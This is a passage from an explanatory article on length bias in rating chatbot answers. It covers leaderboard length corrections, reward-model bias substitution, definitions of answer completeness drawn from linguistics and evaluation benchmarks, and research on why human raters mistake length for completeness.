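| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

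When LMSYS corrected for length alone, Grok-2-mini fell nine places and Claude 3 Opus rose two. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS corrected for formatting.

Arena still maintains a style-controlled ranking of text models. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user, andreferretti, reported that the public dataset for that ranking was missing a model in the website's top ten. The dataset's maintainer then updated it by hand, which suggests that the dataset is supposed to match the ranking on the website.

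### Why the correction can't recognise padding

The correction does not account for content. Both long answers about boiling water have 900 characters and the short answer has 161, so the ratio (using characters instead of tokens) is 0.70 in either comparison. The formula therefore makes the same adjustment for the answer that explains vapour pressure as for the one that uses its extra space to discuss Anders Celsius.

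Arena acknowledges that length may correlate with real quality that the formula doesn't measure. For example, explaining a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better. Arena said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

The formatting results show that one feature's coefficient can partly reflect the effect of another. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. It dropped to 0.031 once length was included, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists. The coefficient for length might shrink in the same way if LMSYS could add a measure of useful content.

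A single coefficient also assumes that length has the same effect on every question. Bu and colleagues found that this assumption can lower a reward model's accuracy. Their uncorrected model chose the wrong answer in 64.2% of pairs labelled length-neutral and 19.5% of those labelled length-sensitive. Two existing corrections reduced the first error rate to 37.2% and 39.1% but raised the second to 44.3% and 45.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1% and 57.9%. A version that let the weight on length depend on the question reached 63.2%. Removing the influence of length therefore also removed something that helped to predict people's choices. Because the labels depend on which answer raters chose, the results don't show that either correction made the model worse at recognising good answers.

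Comparing a corrected score with human votes raises the same difficulty. AlpacaEval, the set of test questions that Hu and colleagues used, has a length-controlled win rate that adjusts a model judge's verdicts. It gave the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, although people had preferred them only 10.8% of the time. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to a fault in the correction. They may be right, but if the human raters had a length bias, a good correction should disagree with them, so the size of the gap alone can't show whether the correction is at fault.

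Correctness is a firmer standard than agreement with raters. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise correct answer of about 171 words or a wordy correct one of about 477. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer higher equally often in both cases. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was wordy, but several newer ones did so more often when it was concise. The newer models' developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for wordiness, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The same comparison with human raters would test whether length leads them to choose a wrong answer, without requiring them to be indifferent to length in general.

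### When fixing one bias produces another

Correcting for length bias can have side effects when developers use the correction in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias from the reward, such as a preference for length, pushes training towards another feature that the reward model also favours. They call this reward bias substitution.

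In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

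Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discouraged hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" add length, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway, so dropping these phrases raises the score in two ways. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence, but the fall in accuracy could have a simpler cause, since a model that has to write less may also be less able to work out its answer. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in other settings.

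A correction can also look successful on average while failing on particular questions. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that reduced the average correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. After the correction, the four most advanced models favoured shorter answers among those to the same question. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer ones.

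These findings concern reward models, but developers who train their models to climb a corrected leaderboard create a similar pressure. A model that can no longer gain from length may gain from sounding more certain. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a model's answers after training for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as well as for correctness. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without creating another.

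## What makes an answer complete

A complete answer contains every required element, correctly stated. A required element is a piece of content without which some part of the question stays open for this asker. Completeness is therefore a relation between an answer, a question and the purpose for which someone asks it. Let R(q, p) be the set of required elements for question q and purpose p, and let C(a) be everything that answer a states correctly. Then

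a is complete for q and p if every element of R(q, p) is also in C(a)

Length does not appear in this condition. An extra sentence can make an incomplete answer complete only by supplying an element that was missing.

### Required, useful and unwanted content

A piece of content is required if removing it would leave part of the question unanswered. It is useful if the question would still be answered without it but the asker would lose something of value. It is unwanted if the asker would lose nothing, usually because it repeats, distracts or misleads. In the answers about boiling water, the condition about vapour pressure is required, the longer cooking time is useful and the history of the Celsius scale is unwanted, though someone preparing a talk on Anders Celsius would want that history.

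Completeness is easy to confuse with four other properties. Suppose a library closes at 6 pm and a visitor asks, "When does the library close today?"

| Property | Answer | Where it differs from completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | "At 6 pm." | Complete, but leaves out relevant facts such as tomorrow's hours |
| Detailed | "Staff set the lock on the east door to a different hour each weekday." | Precise, but gives no closing time |
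| Long | Three paragraphs on the library's history | Long, but gives no closing time |
| Correct | "In the evening." | True, but too vague for someone planning a visit |

A correct, exhaustive answer is always complete because it includes everything relevant, and therefore everything required. An answer can be detailed, long or correct and still leave out something required. A complete answer can also contain an error. "At 6 pm, and the café closes at 7" is still complete if the café closes at 5, because the visitor's question didn't require the café's closing time.

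### Grice on how much to say

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) is a well-known philosophical source for the idea that purpose determines the right amount of information. Grice argued that listeners work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words by assuming that speakers are cooperating and following certain maxims. Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should give as much information as is required "for the current purposes of the exchange", and no more. He compares this to repairing a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

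Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, because excess information might only waste time and the maxim of relevance might already exclude it. But excess information can also raise side issues, and listeners may wrongly assume that the speaker had a reason for including it. He lists brevity separately, under manner of speaking, so his scheme distinguishes the amount of information from the number of words. Repeating the boiling point three times would break the rule about brevity, while adding the history of the Celsius scale would give the asker new information, but more than the question required.

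In another of Grice's examples, A is planning a holiday in France and asks B where a friend lives. B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France", knowing that A needs more. Grice explains that B does not know the town and won't make a claim without adequate evidence. The reply is incomplete for A's purpose, but it is better than an invented town. A rater can therefore call an answer incomplete without blaming the answerer.

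Grice also offers some support for including useful elements. He notes that people often give information without knowing how the recipient will use it, and thinks a speaker should generally include a detail that would answer many likely follow-up questions. He makes this point while explaining why "a house" usually suggests someone else's house, so it isn't a general argument for longer answers. He doesn't give a procedure for working out what a particular question requires.

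### Questions that divide the possibilities

Semantics, the study of meaning, defines completeness more exactly. In the theory associated with Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, a question divides the ways the world might be into groups called cells. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* summarises the theory as putting two possibilities in the same cell if the true complete answer is the same in both. A complete answer picks out one cell. *Mention Some of All* gives the example of asking whether it is raining in California, which has one cell for rain and one for no rain.

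If only Ana, Ben and Carla could have attended a meeting, the question "Who was at the meeting?" has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, because each person was either there or not. "Ana was there" leaves four cells. "Ana and Ben were there" leaves two, because Carla may have been there as well. "Only Ana and Ben were there" leaves one, so it is complete.

In *Questions*, Groenendijk and Stokhof call an answer weakly exhaustive if it lists every true instance, and strongly exhaustive if it also states that the list is finished. Listeners often infer that the list is finished without being told, since people usually take a reply to give all the information on its topic. Even a strongly exhaustive answer needn't include everything relevant, so a list of attendees can be strongly exhaustive without mentioning what they discussed.

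Adding text to a complete answer can also make it incomplete. In an example from the same chapter, John believes that Mary, Suzy and Bill are coming to dinner, but only Mary and Suzy are, so it would be wrong to say that John knows who is coming. By the same reasoning, a list that names everyone at the meeting and one person who stayed at home is incomplete, because the extra name contradicts a required element, that nobody else was there.

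Other questions need only one instance. Groenendijk and Stokhof imagine a tourist who asks, "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" Either the railway station or a particular bookshop is a complete answer. Someone setting up a distribution network for foreign newspapers could ask the same question and need a list of every shop that sells one. Linguists call the tourist's reading "mention-some" and the distributor's "mention-all".

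Groenendijk and Stokhof object to the view that the tourist simply settles for part of the full answer. "Not at the Bijenkorf" (a Dutch department store) is also part of the full answer, because it rules out some possibilities, but it doesn't help the tourist. They take this to suggest that the question has two distinct meanings. *Mention Some of All* instead derives the apparent ambiguity from Grice-like assumptions about rational cooperation. On either account, the wording alone may not show whether the asker needs one instance or all of them, so the rater has to consider the asker's purpose.

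The theory works best when the possible answers are known in advance. "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" fits well, with one cell for each temperature. The possible answers to "Why is the temperature lower on a mountain?" are much harder to list, and someone has to decide how far the explanation must go. Researchers who evaluate explanations have therefore written their own working definitions of completeness.

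### Definitions that researchers use

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare answers and explain their choices. The researchers define completeness as adequately addressing all aspects of the question or providing all the information needed to clarify it. These two tests can give different results. The long incomplete answer about boiling water addresses both aspects of the question by giving a temperature and attributing the difference to lower air pressure, but it doesn't explain how pressure affects boiling.

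Their example about baldness shows that the more complete of two answers may still be incomplete. The question was why people lose hair on top of the head but keep it at the sides. An expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes over one that relied on a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics, a major cause.

Completeness was a decisive reason in 12 of 50 explanations from these experts and in 6 of 50 from crowd workers in an earlier project. The two groups judged different questions, so the gap may not come from expertise alone. Xu and colleagues argue that people need to know a subject well to notice what an answer leaves out. The crowd workers cited conciseness more often and preferred short, direct answers, even though these might have been incomplete.

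Jahan and colleagues score completeness from 1 to 5 in LFQA-HP-1M, their collection of human preferences. Their short description of completeness is whether the answer addresses everything the question asks. The instructions for the model that assigns the scores are more demanding, and call for a "comprehensive encapsulation" of the relevant information that the question requires. A complete answer must address every part thoroughly, capture the main points accurately and omit nothing crucial. The instructions don't define each score, so a 4 could mean that one crucial fact is missing or that everything is present but brief. A separate scale for relevance penalises redundant and excess information.

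A third approach is to mark the places where an answer falls short. For the dataset HaluQuestQA, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts highlight faults in answers to 698 questions. They define completeness as addressing all aspects of the question, and their score is, in effect, one minus the share of sentences with a marked fault. A longer answer can therefore score higher than a shorter one that lacks the same fact. If the experts mark one sentence as incomplete in each, a four-sentence answer scores 0.75 and a 20-sentence answer scores 0.95.

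Their example about copyright and trademarks shows how strictly an expert may judge completeness. One answer said that a trademark protects a brand's symbol or logo and a copyright protects content, and used the band AC/DC as an illustration. The expert called it incomplete because it didn't mention creative works beyond music and lyrics. That omission may matter to someone deciding how to protect a novel but not to a reader who only wants to know the basic difference.

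### How GAMUT measures completeness

The most detailed scheme of this kind is GAMUT, a test of factual completeness from Meta. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues built it from 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses (*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, 2026). A language model drafted a rubric for each question, and trained people revised it. GAMUT's results are not evidence about human raters, because a model marks the answers. Its rubrics are still a useful example of how to define completeness.

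Each check in a rubric belongs to one of three tiers. "Answer-Critical" checks cover content the answer needs to be correct and complete, which is close to the definition of a required element. "Valuable" checks cover substantial improvements and "Context" checks cover helpful background, so both correspond to useful elements.

GAMUT's rubrics treat lists in two ways, much like the mention-all and mention-some readings. In a strict list, such as the core ingredients of a dish, every item is necessary. In a flexible list, an answer needs only a minimum number. Suppose a question asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, and the rubric lists seven. One Answer-Critical check might require at least two of them, and seven Valuable checks would each give credit for one dish. A valid dish outside the list doesn't affect the score. If the list has more than seven items, the rubric replaces the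 per-item checks with a few higher thresholds, the highest of which usually requires the whole list. An answer to a flexible-list question can therefore meet the minimum without being exhaustive, but it often needs the whole list to get the top score.

The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, in that order, the score for a tier is

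(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

The total score weights the Answer-Critical tier at 0.6, the Valuable tier at 0.3 and the Context tier at 0.1. An answer that meets every Answer-Critical check and no others scores 60%, which Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues regard as roughly a pass. The formula has no penalty for unwanted material, so correct extra text can raise the score but never lower it.

GAMUT also leans towards longer answers because it selects questions that call for more than a paragraph or two. The average rubric has 15.2 checks, of which 5.9 are Answer-Critical. The 5.9 figure partly reflects the instructions to the drafting model, which suggested at least about five Answer-Critical checks. For a question like the one about the library, that target would turn useful elements into required ones.

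### One answer under four definitions

Suppose someone about to cook asks, "Why do onions make me cry, and how can I stop it?" and is told, "Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates your eyes. Chill the onion first and it will release less." The answer is complete because this person needs only one cause and one workable remedy.

The answer would pass both of Xu and colleagues' tests if it explains enough for the asker. On Jahan and colleagues' scale, a judge who follows the short description could give it a 5, but one who follows the full instructions might give it a 3 or 4 because it isn't thorough. Sachdeva and colleagues' experts might mark it down for not naming the gas, just as they marked down the answer about copyright.

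The GAMUT score depends on who writes the rubric. For example, a rubric might have two Answer-Critical checks, one for the irritating gas and one for naming at least one of three remedies (chilling the onion, using a sharp knife and working under an extractor fan), plus a Valuable check for each remedy. Suppose an answer meets both Answer-Critical checks and one of the three Valuable checks. With no Context checks, the Answer-Critical and Valuable tiers have weights of two-thirds and one-third if they share the spare weight in proportion, and the answer scores about 78%. If another writer requires at least two remedies, and the judge marks that check as partly met, the same answer scores about 61%, even though the asker's needs are the same.

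These definitions differ most on elements that are useful but not required. A researcher who reports that longer answers are "more complete" may mean that they contain more required elements, or only that they cover more of what someone could say. Only the first would show that raters had to prefer the longer answers to get a full one, though the second might still be a good reason to prefer them.

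### Hard cases

A beginner and an expert can ask the same question and need different answers. One example is "How do I undo my last commit?", a question about Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project. An experienced programmer may need only the name of the command. A beginner also needs to know which form of the command keeps their work, because another form erases it. The longer explanation is complete for both, but it includes much that the programmer doesn't want. If raters judged only completeness, the safest strategy would be to write every answer for the least informed reader, which would make answers very long. Raters therefore also need to consider unwanted material.

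GAMUT shows that what an answer must include depends on what the asker already knows. In the version with photographs, someone might ask what a pictured car is and how it performs, and identifying the car is Answer-Critical. When Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues made a version without photographs, they put the car's name in the question and removed the check for identifying it.

A complete answer can require a safety warning that the asker didn't request. Suppose someone writes, "I've just put bleach in the bath. How do I get the limescale off?" Vinegar removes limescale, but mixing it with bleach releases toxic chlorine gas. An answer that recommends vinegar without a warning would fail the asker, who presumably wants to clean the bath safely. If the asker hasn't mentioned bleach, the warning is useful but less clearly required, and advice to store vinegar out of children's reach is probably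 unwanted. A definition of completeness that refers only to the aspects of the question could miss the bleach warning, while one that requires "all necessary information" would include it.

When a question rests on a false assumption, there may be no direct answer that is both true and complete. If nobody chaired the meeting, the complete answer to "Who chaired it?" is that nobody did. Sachdeva and colleagues had their experts mark false assumptions in the questions separately from faults in the answers. One question asked how prisoners become so muscular with terrible nutrition and no supplements, and an expert objected that not every prison serves bad food. One of the two answers included the point that prison food does contain calories and protein, and the other included free time for exercise. A complete answer here must correct the assumption about food, because the correction is part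 of the explanation, and must also answer the rest of the question.

Experts found such misconceptions in about 40% of the questions on technology and economics. Some of these may be harmless exaggerations, as the prison example suggests. A complete answer needs to correct only those that would leave the asker with a false answer or unable to use a true one.

An element that is mentioned but wrong does not count towards completeness, and it can do more harm than an omission. Suppose an answer meets four of five Answer-Critical checks in GAMUT. If the fifth is missing, the tier score is 4/5, or 80%. If the answer contradicts the fifth, the score is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 33%. But the judge has to allow for imprecision. In an example from GAMUT's instructions, an engine has a displacement of 269 cubic inches. "Around 270" meets the check, "between 250 and 300" partly meets it, and "340" contradicts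 it.

An answer that addresses every part of the question but gets one part wrong is incomplete under the definition used here. Schemes that score completeness and factual accuracy separately need a rule for this case, because without one a rater could give the answer full marks for completeness.

Completeness is least helpful for open-ended requests. If someone asks for a four-line poem about their grandmother's garden, the text only has to be a poem, have four lines and be about the garden, and thousands of poems would qualify. Groenendijk and Stokhof make a similar point about open questions such as "What are questions?" They say people create answers to these questions instead of choosing from a fixed set, and judge the answers as good or bad, or more or less helpful, instead of true or false. Jahan and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by excluding requests for poems, jokes and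 other creative work from their dataset.

A rater can reject a poem that has the wrong number of lines or the wrong subject. But if two poems both meet the request, they are equally complete, and the rater has to choose between them on other grounds, such as imagery or rhythm.

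## How a short answer can contain everything required

Once an answer correctly states every required element, more text cannot make it more complete, though it can add useful or unwanted material. The minimum length of a complete answer depends on how many elements the question requires and how many words each one takes.

### The boiling-water answer, phrase by phrase

The 35-word answer about boiling water divides into four parts:

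| Phrase | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." | The boiling point |
| "It boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding pressure." | The condition for boiling |
| "Air pressure is lower on a mountain," | The difference in pressure |
| "so the water reaches that point at a lower temperature." | No further required element, but a link between the two facts before it |

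Deleting the second sentence leaves 25 words:

> Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. Air pressure is lower on a mountain, so water boils at a lower temperature there.

The condition about vapour pressure is gone, and "that point" no longer refers to anything. The long incomplete answer has the same gap.

Deleting the last clause does less harm. All three required elements survive, but readers have to draw the conclusion themselves, so the clause makes the answer clearer without making it more complete. The answer could also be shorter. This version has 18 words and the same three elements:

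> 100 °C. Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the surrounding pressure, which is lower on a mountain.

A minimal sufficient answer is the shortest one that is still correct, clear and complete. What counts as clear depends on the reader. Someone who has never seen the term "vapour pressure" may find an answer that relies on it too compressed.

### YapBench and the minimal sufficient answer

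YapBench (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*) tests how much chatbots write when a short answer would do. It pairs each of 304 English prompts with a minimal sufficient answer, called the baseline. Sixty prompts contain little or no information, such as "help" or a row of smileys, and mostly call for a brief request to clarify. Another 126 call for a single fact, and 118 call for one line of code or a single command.

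Borisov and colleagues require each prompt to set one task that has one correct answer in ordinary usage and doesn't rely on an earlier conversation. The baseline answer must be short enough that removing any part would make it wrong or unclear. If several short answers are correct, they use the most common one. They revise or remove a prompt if people disagree about its minimal answer.

A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the baseline:

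max(0, L − B)

Here L is the length of the model's answer and B is the length of the baseline. One example prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, and the baseline is "0", which is one character long. An answer of 147 characters that adds the Fahrenheit value and a note on impurities and pressure scores 146. Elsewhere the paper gives "0°C" as the baseline for almost the same question, so even here the minimum is slightly uncertain, but the two-character difference is small compared with 146.

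Borisov and colleagues calculate each model's overall figure by averaging its median scores in the three categories. Of the 76 models they tested, some listed twice because they have a separate reasoning mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest figure, 22.7 extra characters, and GLM-4.5 had the highest, 1,427. The middle of the table is about 274 characters, or roughly 45 words.

A model that is brief on one kind of prompt can be wordy on another. GPT-5 wrote a median of 8.5 extra characters on factual questions and 272.5 on unclear prompts, while Grok 4.1 Fast wrote 263 on factual questions and 27 on unclear prompts.

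The score doesn't depend on what the answer says, so a model that gave the freezing point as "5" would score zero. Borisov and colleagues left out a check for correctness because they expect almost any modern chatbot to get the factual and coding prompts right. Useful elements also count as excess, including the Fahrenheit value that an American reader might want.

YapBench's baselines are meant to be minimal sufficient answers, which Borisov and colleagues define as ones that raters still find sufficient, but the procedure they describe is an internal review in which they trimmed each baseline themselves. They also chose prompts that suit short answers and excluded those without a stable minimal answer. YapBench is good evidence that chatbots often write far more than a simple question needs, but we can't use it to estimate how many everyday questions are that simple.

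### Expert answers to legal questions

Legal research is a harder case because a complete answer can require many elements. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practising American attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions, each with a reference answer and a rubric. In one question, a haulage company leased two refrigerated trailers that broke down, and their manufacturer then went bankrupt. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm.

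That question has 12 criteria, compared with an average of 9.4 per question. The attorneys considered each criterion necessary for a correct answer and the whole list sufficient, so the criteria are very close to required elements. A model passes a question only if its answer meets every criterion and its cited sources are genuine.

The attorneys' reference answers average 536 words, or about 57 words per criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers of the 13 models, averaging about 2,320 words, and passed 38.5% of the questions. It earned 85.6% of the available credit, so its answers usually covered most of what the attorneys required but still left something out. GPT-5.5 passed 40.0% with about 990 words, less than half as many, and the difference in pass rates is well within chance.

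Drozdov and colleagues describe the extra length as "largely structural and expository". The models added headings, worked through legal points that nobody contested, and recited background that the question didn't require. This description comes from reading answers to the public sample, which has only five questions. The attorneys wrote both the reference answers and the criteria, which probably helped them meet the criteria in few words. Even so, the reference answers are good evidence that an answer with nine or ten required elements can fit into about 500 words.

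Across the 13 models, though, those with longer answers tended to have higher pass rates. The Spearman correlation between average length and pass rate was about 0.7, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. Drozdov and colleagues think this reflects the models' general ability more than their wordiness, and point out that GPT-5.5 had the second-highest pass rate with some of the shortest answers. Only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the attorneys, at about 350 words, and it had the lowest pass rate, 12.6%. It is also a small model, so limited knowledge rather than brevity may explain its low pass rate.

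Ability is a plausible explanation, but length may also have helped. Attorneys know which points decide a case and can leave out the rest. A model that is less sure which points matter can cover more of the possible criteria by writing more, and the rubric doesn't penalize extra words. Separating the two explanations would require short and long answers from the same model. These results don't show what human raters prefer, because a model judged the answers, although it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria they checked.

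### Shortening an existing answer

Research with people provides some evidence on whether a long answer is still adequate when shortened. In *Concise Answers to Complex Questions*, Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023) made four summaries of each of 175 human-written answers, many of them from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Two of the summaries were model-written. The other two used sentences that people had picked from the original, one with light editing so that they made sense alone and one without. In the wider collection these answers came from, the originals averaged only about six sentences, which is short by the standards of current chatbots, and the picked sentences came to about a third of that length.

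Crowd workers first saw only the question and one summary, and judged whether the summary answered the question. They then saw the original answer and judged that too. Depending on the method, they called 61% to 68% of the summaries adequate, and more than 90% at least partly adequate. They called the original answers adequate only about 82% of the time, so shortening lowered that rate by 14 to 21 percentage points.

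Most workers considered 168 of the originals adequate, and 160 of these (95%) had at least one summary that most workers found adequate, fluent and faithful to the original. This suggests a good short version nearly always existed, although each method on its own produced one only 60% to 67% of the time. The workers judged adequacy before they saw the full answer, so they may have missed omissions in subjects they didn't know.

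Sometimes changing a few words was enough to make a summary adequate. One question asked why car sickness is worse when you look down at a phone or book. The first summary was a sentence from the original about what happens when "these parts" send the brain conflicting information. Workers found it only partly adequate, but they found it adequate after an edit replaced "these parts" with the eyes, ears and muscles.

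Potluri and colleagues also examined 60 fluent summaries that were inadequate even though the original answer was adequate. About 60% of them needed a few more sentences, often because the original gave several reasons and the summary kept only one. Some omitted a disclaimer, such as a note that the answer was only about poverty in the United States. About a quarter of the originals were too complex to shorten without extensive rewriting.

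One failed summary answered a question about why people sometimes wake up seconds before their alarm. It named two causes, the body's internal regulation and confirmation bias, but left out the original's explanation of the second, that people remember the few mornings when they woke just in time and forget all the others. Without that explanation, most readers learn very little from the summary.

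### More statements, more chances of error

Extra text can also make an answer less accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker split each biography into individual facts and looked for support on Wikipedia and through Google. It found support for 94.5% of the facts in the 100-word biographies and 90.5% in the 500-word ones. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses and pieces of music, the supported share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

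The drop of four percentage points means that the share of unsupported facts rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many facts as a 100-word one, it contains between eight and nine times as many unsupported ones.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model starts with the facts it is most reliable on and moves to less certain details when it has to keep writing. They tested two other explanations and found little support for either. Inserting an error into the first sentence didn't make the rest of the biography less accurate. A section about someone's career was also about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words on another topic or more than 400. But accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points when the model spread 400 words over two topics instead of using them all on one. This evidence is fairly convincing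 for GPT-4o, the only model they tested.

Even if accuracy stays the same throughout, a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one error. If each statement has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n statements is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each statement independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 44% in an answer with 14 statements and about 81% in one with 41. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of models on financial tasks, found this pattern in answers from Kimi K3. In the quarter of answers with the fewest claims, 43% contained a claim that was false or that the checkers couldn't verify, compared with 81% in the quarter with the most claims. The share of individual claims with this problem stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%.

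A short answer can have fewer errors just because it makes fewer claims. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared one-sentence answers with detailed ones on 50 questions, using a model judge to check whether the source text supported each claim. The short answers did better at first, but the detailed ones did better after a correction for length. The total number of errors still matters to the asker when the extra claims are unnecessary, because each one adds a risk of error and little benefit. Leaving out required claims to avoid errors makes the answer incomplete.

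Accuracy doesn't always decline with length either. Among the models tested in *Beyond Precision* (2026), only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed a trade-off between covering more facts and getting them right, and only in its very long answers. The paper concludes that longer answers are "neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality".

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a larger benefit from brevity. Large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points when the prompt limited them to 50 words for mathematics or 10 words for reading comprehension. But Hakim tested this only on 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which large models had done worse than small ones. Because the standard prompt had produced those failures, almost any change to it might have helped. The limit also did not narrow the gap between large and small models on questions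 that required combining several sentences of a passage, where Hakim thinks the longer reasoning was useful.

### When an answer is too short

Some questions need longer answers than they appear to. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) tested models on questions that contain a false claim, such as that drinking milk protects against prostate cancer. Answers of 400 to 800 characters were generally the most accurate, and those under 200 tended to be less accurate, probably because they were too short to both correct the claim and answer the question. Harder questions may also have drawn longer answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The short answer about boiling water has 195 characters with spaces, which is enough because that question contains no false claim to correct.

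How an answer is shortened can also affect whether it is complete. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that tells a model to give a complete answer in about 200 words and then encourages it to stop at the end of a sentence. Across three small models and 330 questions, the method reduced the total amount of text by 47.6%, and a model judge rated 77% of the answers complete. When the ordinary answers were instead cut to achieve the same saving, the judge rated only 11% complete, or 40% if the unfinished last sentence was also removed. Yet the cut answers kept 58% of the original content, compared with 37% for the answers written to be short.

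One question was to explain the base rate fallacy and give five examples of how politicians use it. The ordinary answer was 618 tokens long. Without the safeguards against stopping mid-sentence, the method produced a 390-token answer that ended partway through the third example. The full method included all five examples in 421 tokens, only 31 more than the incomplete answer.

An answer can end with a finished sentence and still leave something out, as Alyosify and colleagues acknowledge. Their judge found missing information in 22.9% of the shortened answers and 12.6% of the ordinary ones. These figures are doubtful because the judge reported missing information too often and agreed only weakly with manual checks (a kappa of 0.26). A manual check of 24 shortened answers found none incomplete, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 12% of all the shortened answers were incomplete,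 a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty.

Alyosify and colleagues suspect that the fixed 200-word target was part of the problem because it left too little space for broad questions with several parts. The target was also longer than some other questions needed. On one mathematics question, the ordinary answer was complete at 183 tokens, but the method meant to shorten answers produced one of 260 tokens.

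## Why raters take length as a sign of completeness

A rater may pick the long incomplete answer about boiling water over the short complete one for several reasons. The rater may have relied on length to avoid checking, or may have checked and missed the gap in the explanation. The rater may have noticed what the short answer leaves out because the two were side by side, or may have thought the longer one sounded more expert. The rater may also have started without a clear idea of what the answer needed and formed one while reading.

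These explanations are compatible with each other. Psychologists worked out most of them long before chatbots existed, so much of the evidence comes from people who were judging something else:

| Explanation | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Length is easier to judge than content | Students | Persuasive messages |
| Missing content is hard to notice | Students | Descriptions of bicycles and cars |
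| Comparison exposes the shorter answer's gaps | Participants in studies of choice | Dictionaries, tableware and other goods |
| Short answers seem less expert | Students, and separately a language model | Persuasive messages (students), chatbot answers (the model) |
| Raters form their views on the spot | Raters | Chatbot answers, but not their length |

### Length as a substitute for checking

A rater can see which of two answers is longer in a second or two, but checking them properly takes much more time. The specialists whom Xu and colleagues hired to compare answers in their own fields reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

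*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two ways a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think carefully about the message's merits. On the peripheral route, they respond to a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. People are more likely to rely on cues when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the content, so even a conscientious rater may have to fall back on them when comparing two answers about an unfamiliar subject, such as tax law.

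Petty and Cacioppo tested part of this theory in 1984. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), a Japanese summary of the experiment, participants read a message about a graduation exam to be introduced either the following year or ten years later. The later date made the exam largely irrelevant to them. The message had either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected people's opinions but the quality did not. When it was a year away, quality mattered, and extra arguments made a strong message more persuasive and a weak one less so.

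Nine arguments contain more material than three, so this experiment doesn't isolate length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler came closer in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1985) by keeping the number of arguments at three and varying their length. They first asked 120 psychology students to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it. A week or two later, the students read an interview with someone who opposed preservation. Each argument took about 160 words in the long version and about 70 to 80 in the short one. The long version had a little more detail but made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated the two versions as similarly strong.

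The table averages the results for strong and weak arguments. A higher opinion score means that the message had moved the student further towards the speaker's view, from a starting average of 2.18 on a 15-point scale:

| Items the student had listed | Opinion, long | Opinion, short | Speaker's expertise, long | Speaker's expertise, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 5.39 | 3.90 | 9.51 | 9.55 |
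| 4 to 6 | 4.06 | 3.86 | 9.95 | 9.43 |
| More than 6 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 10.40 | 8.19 |

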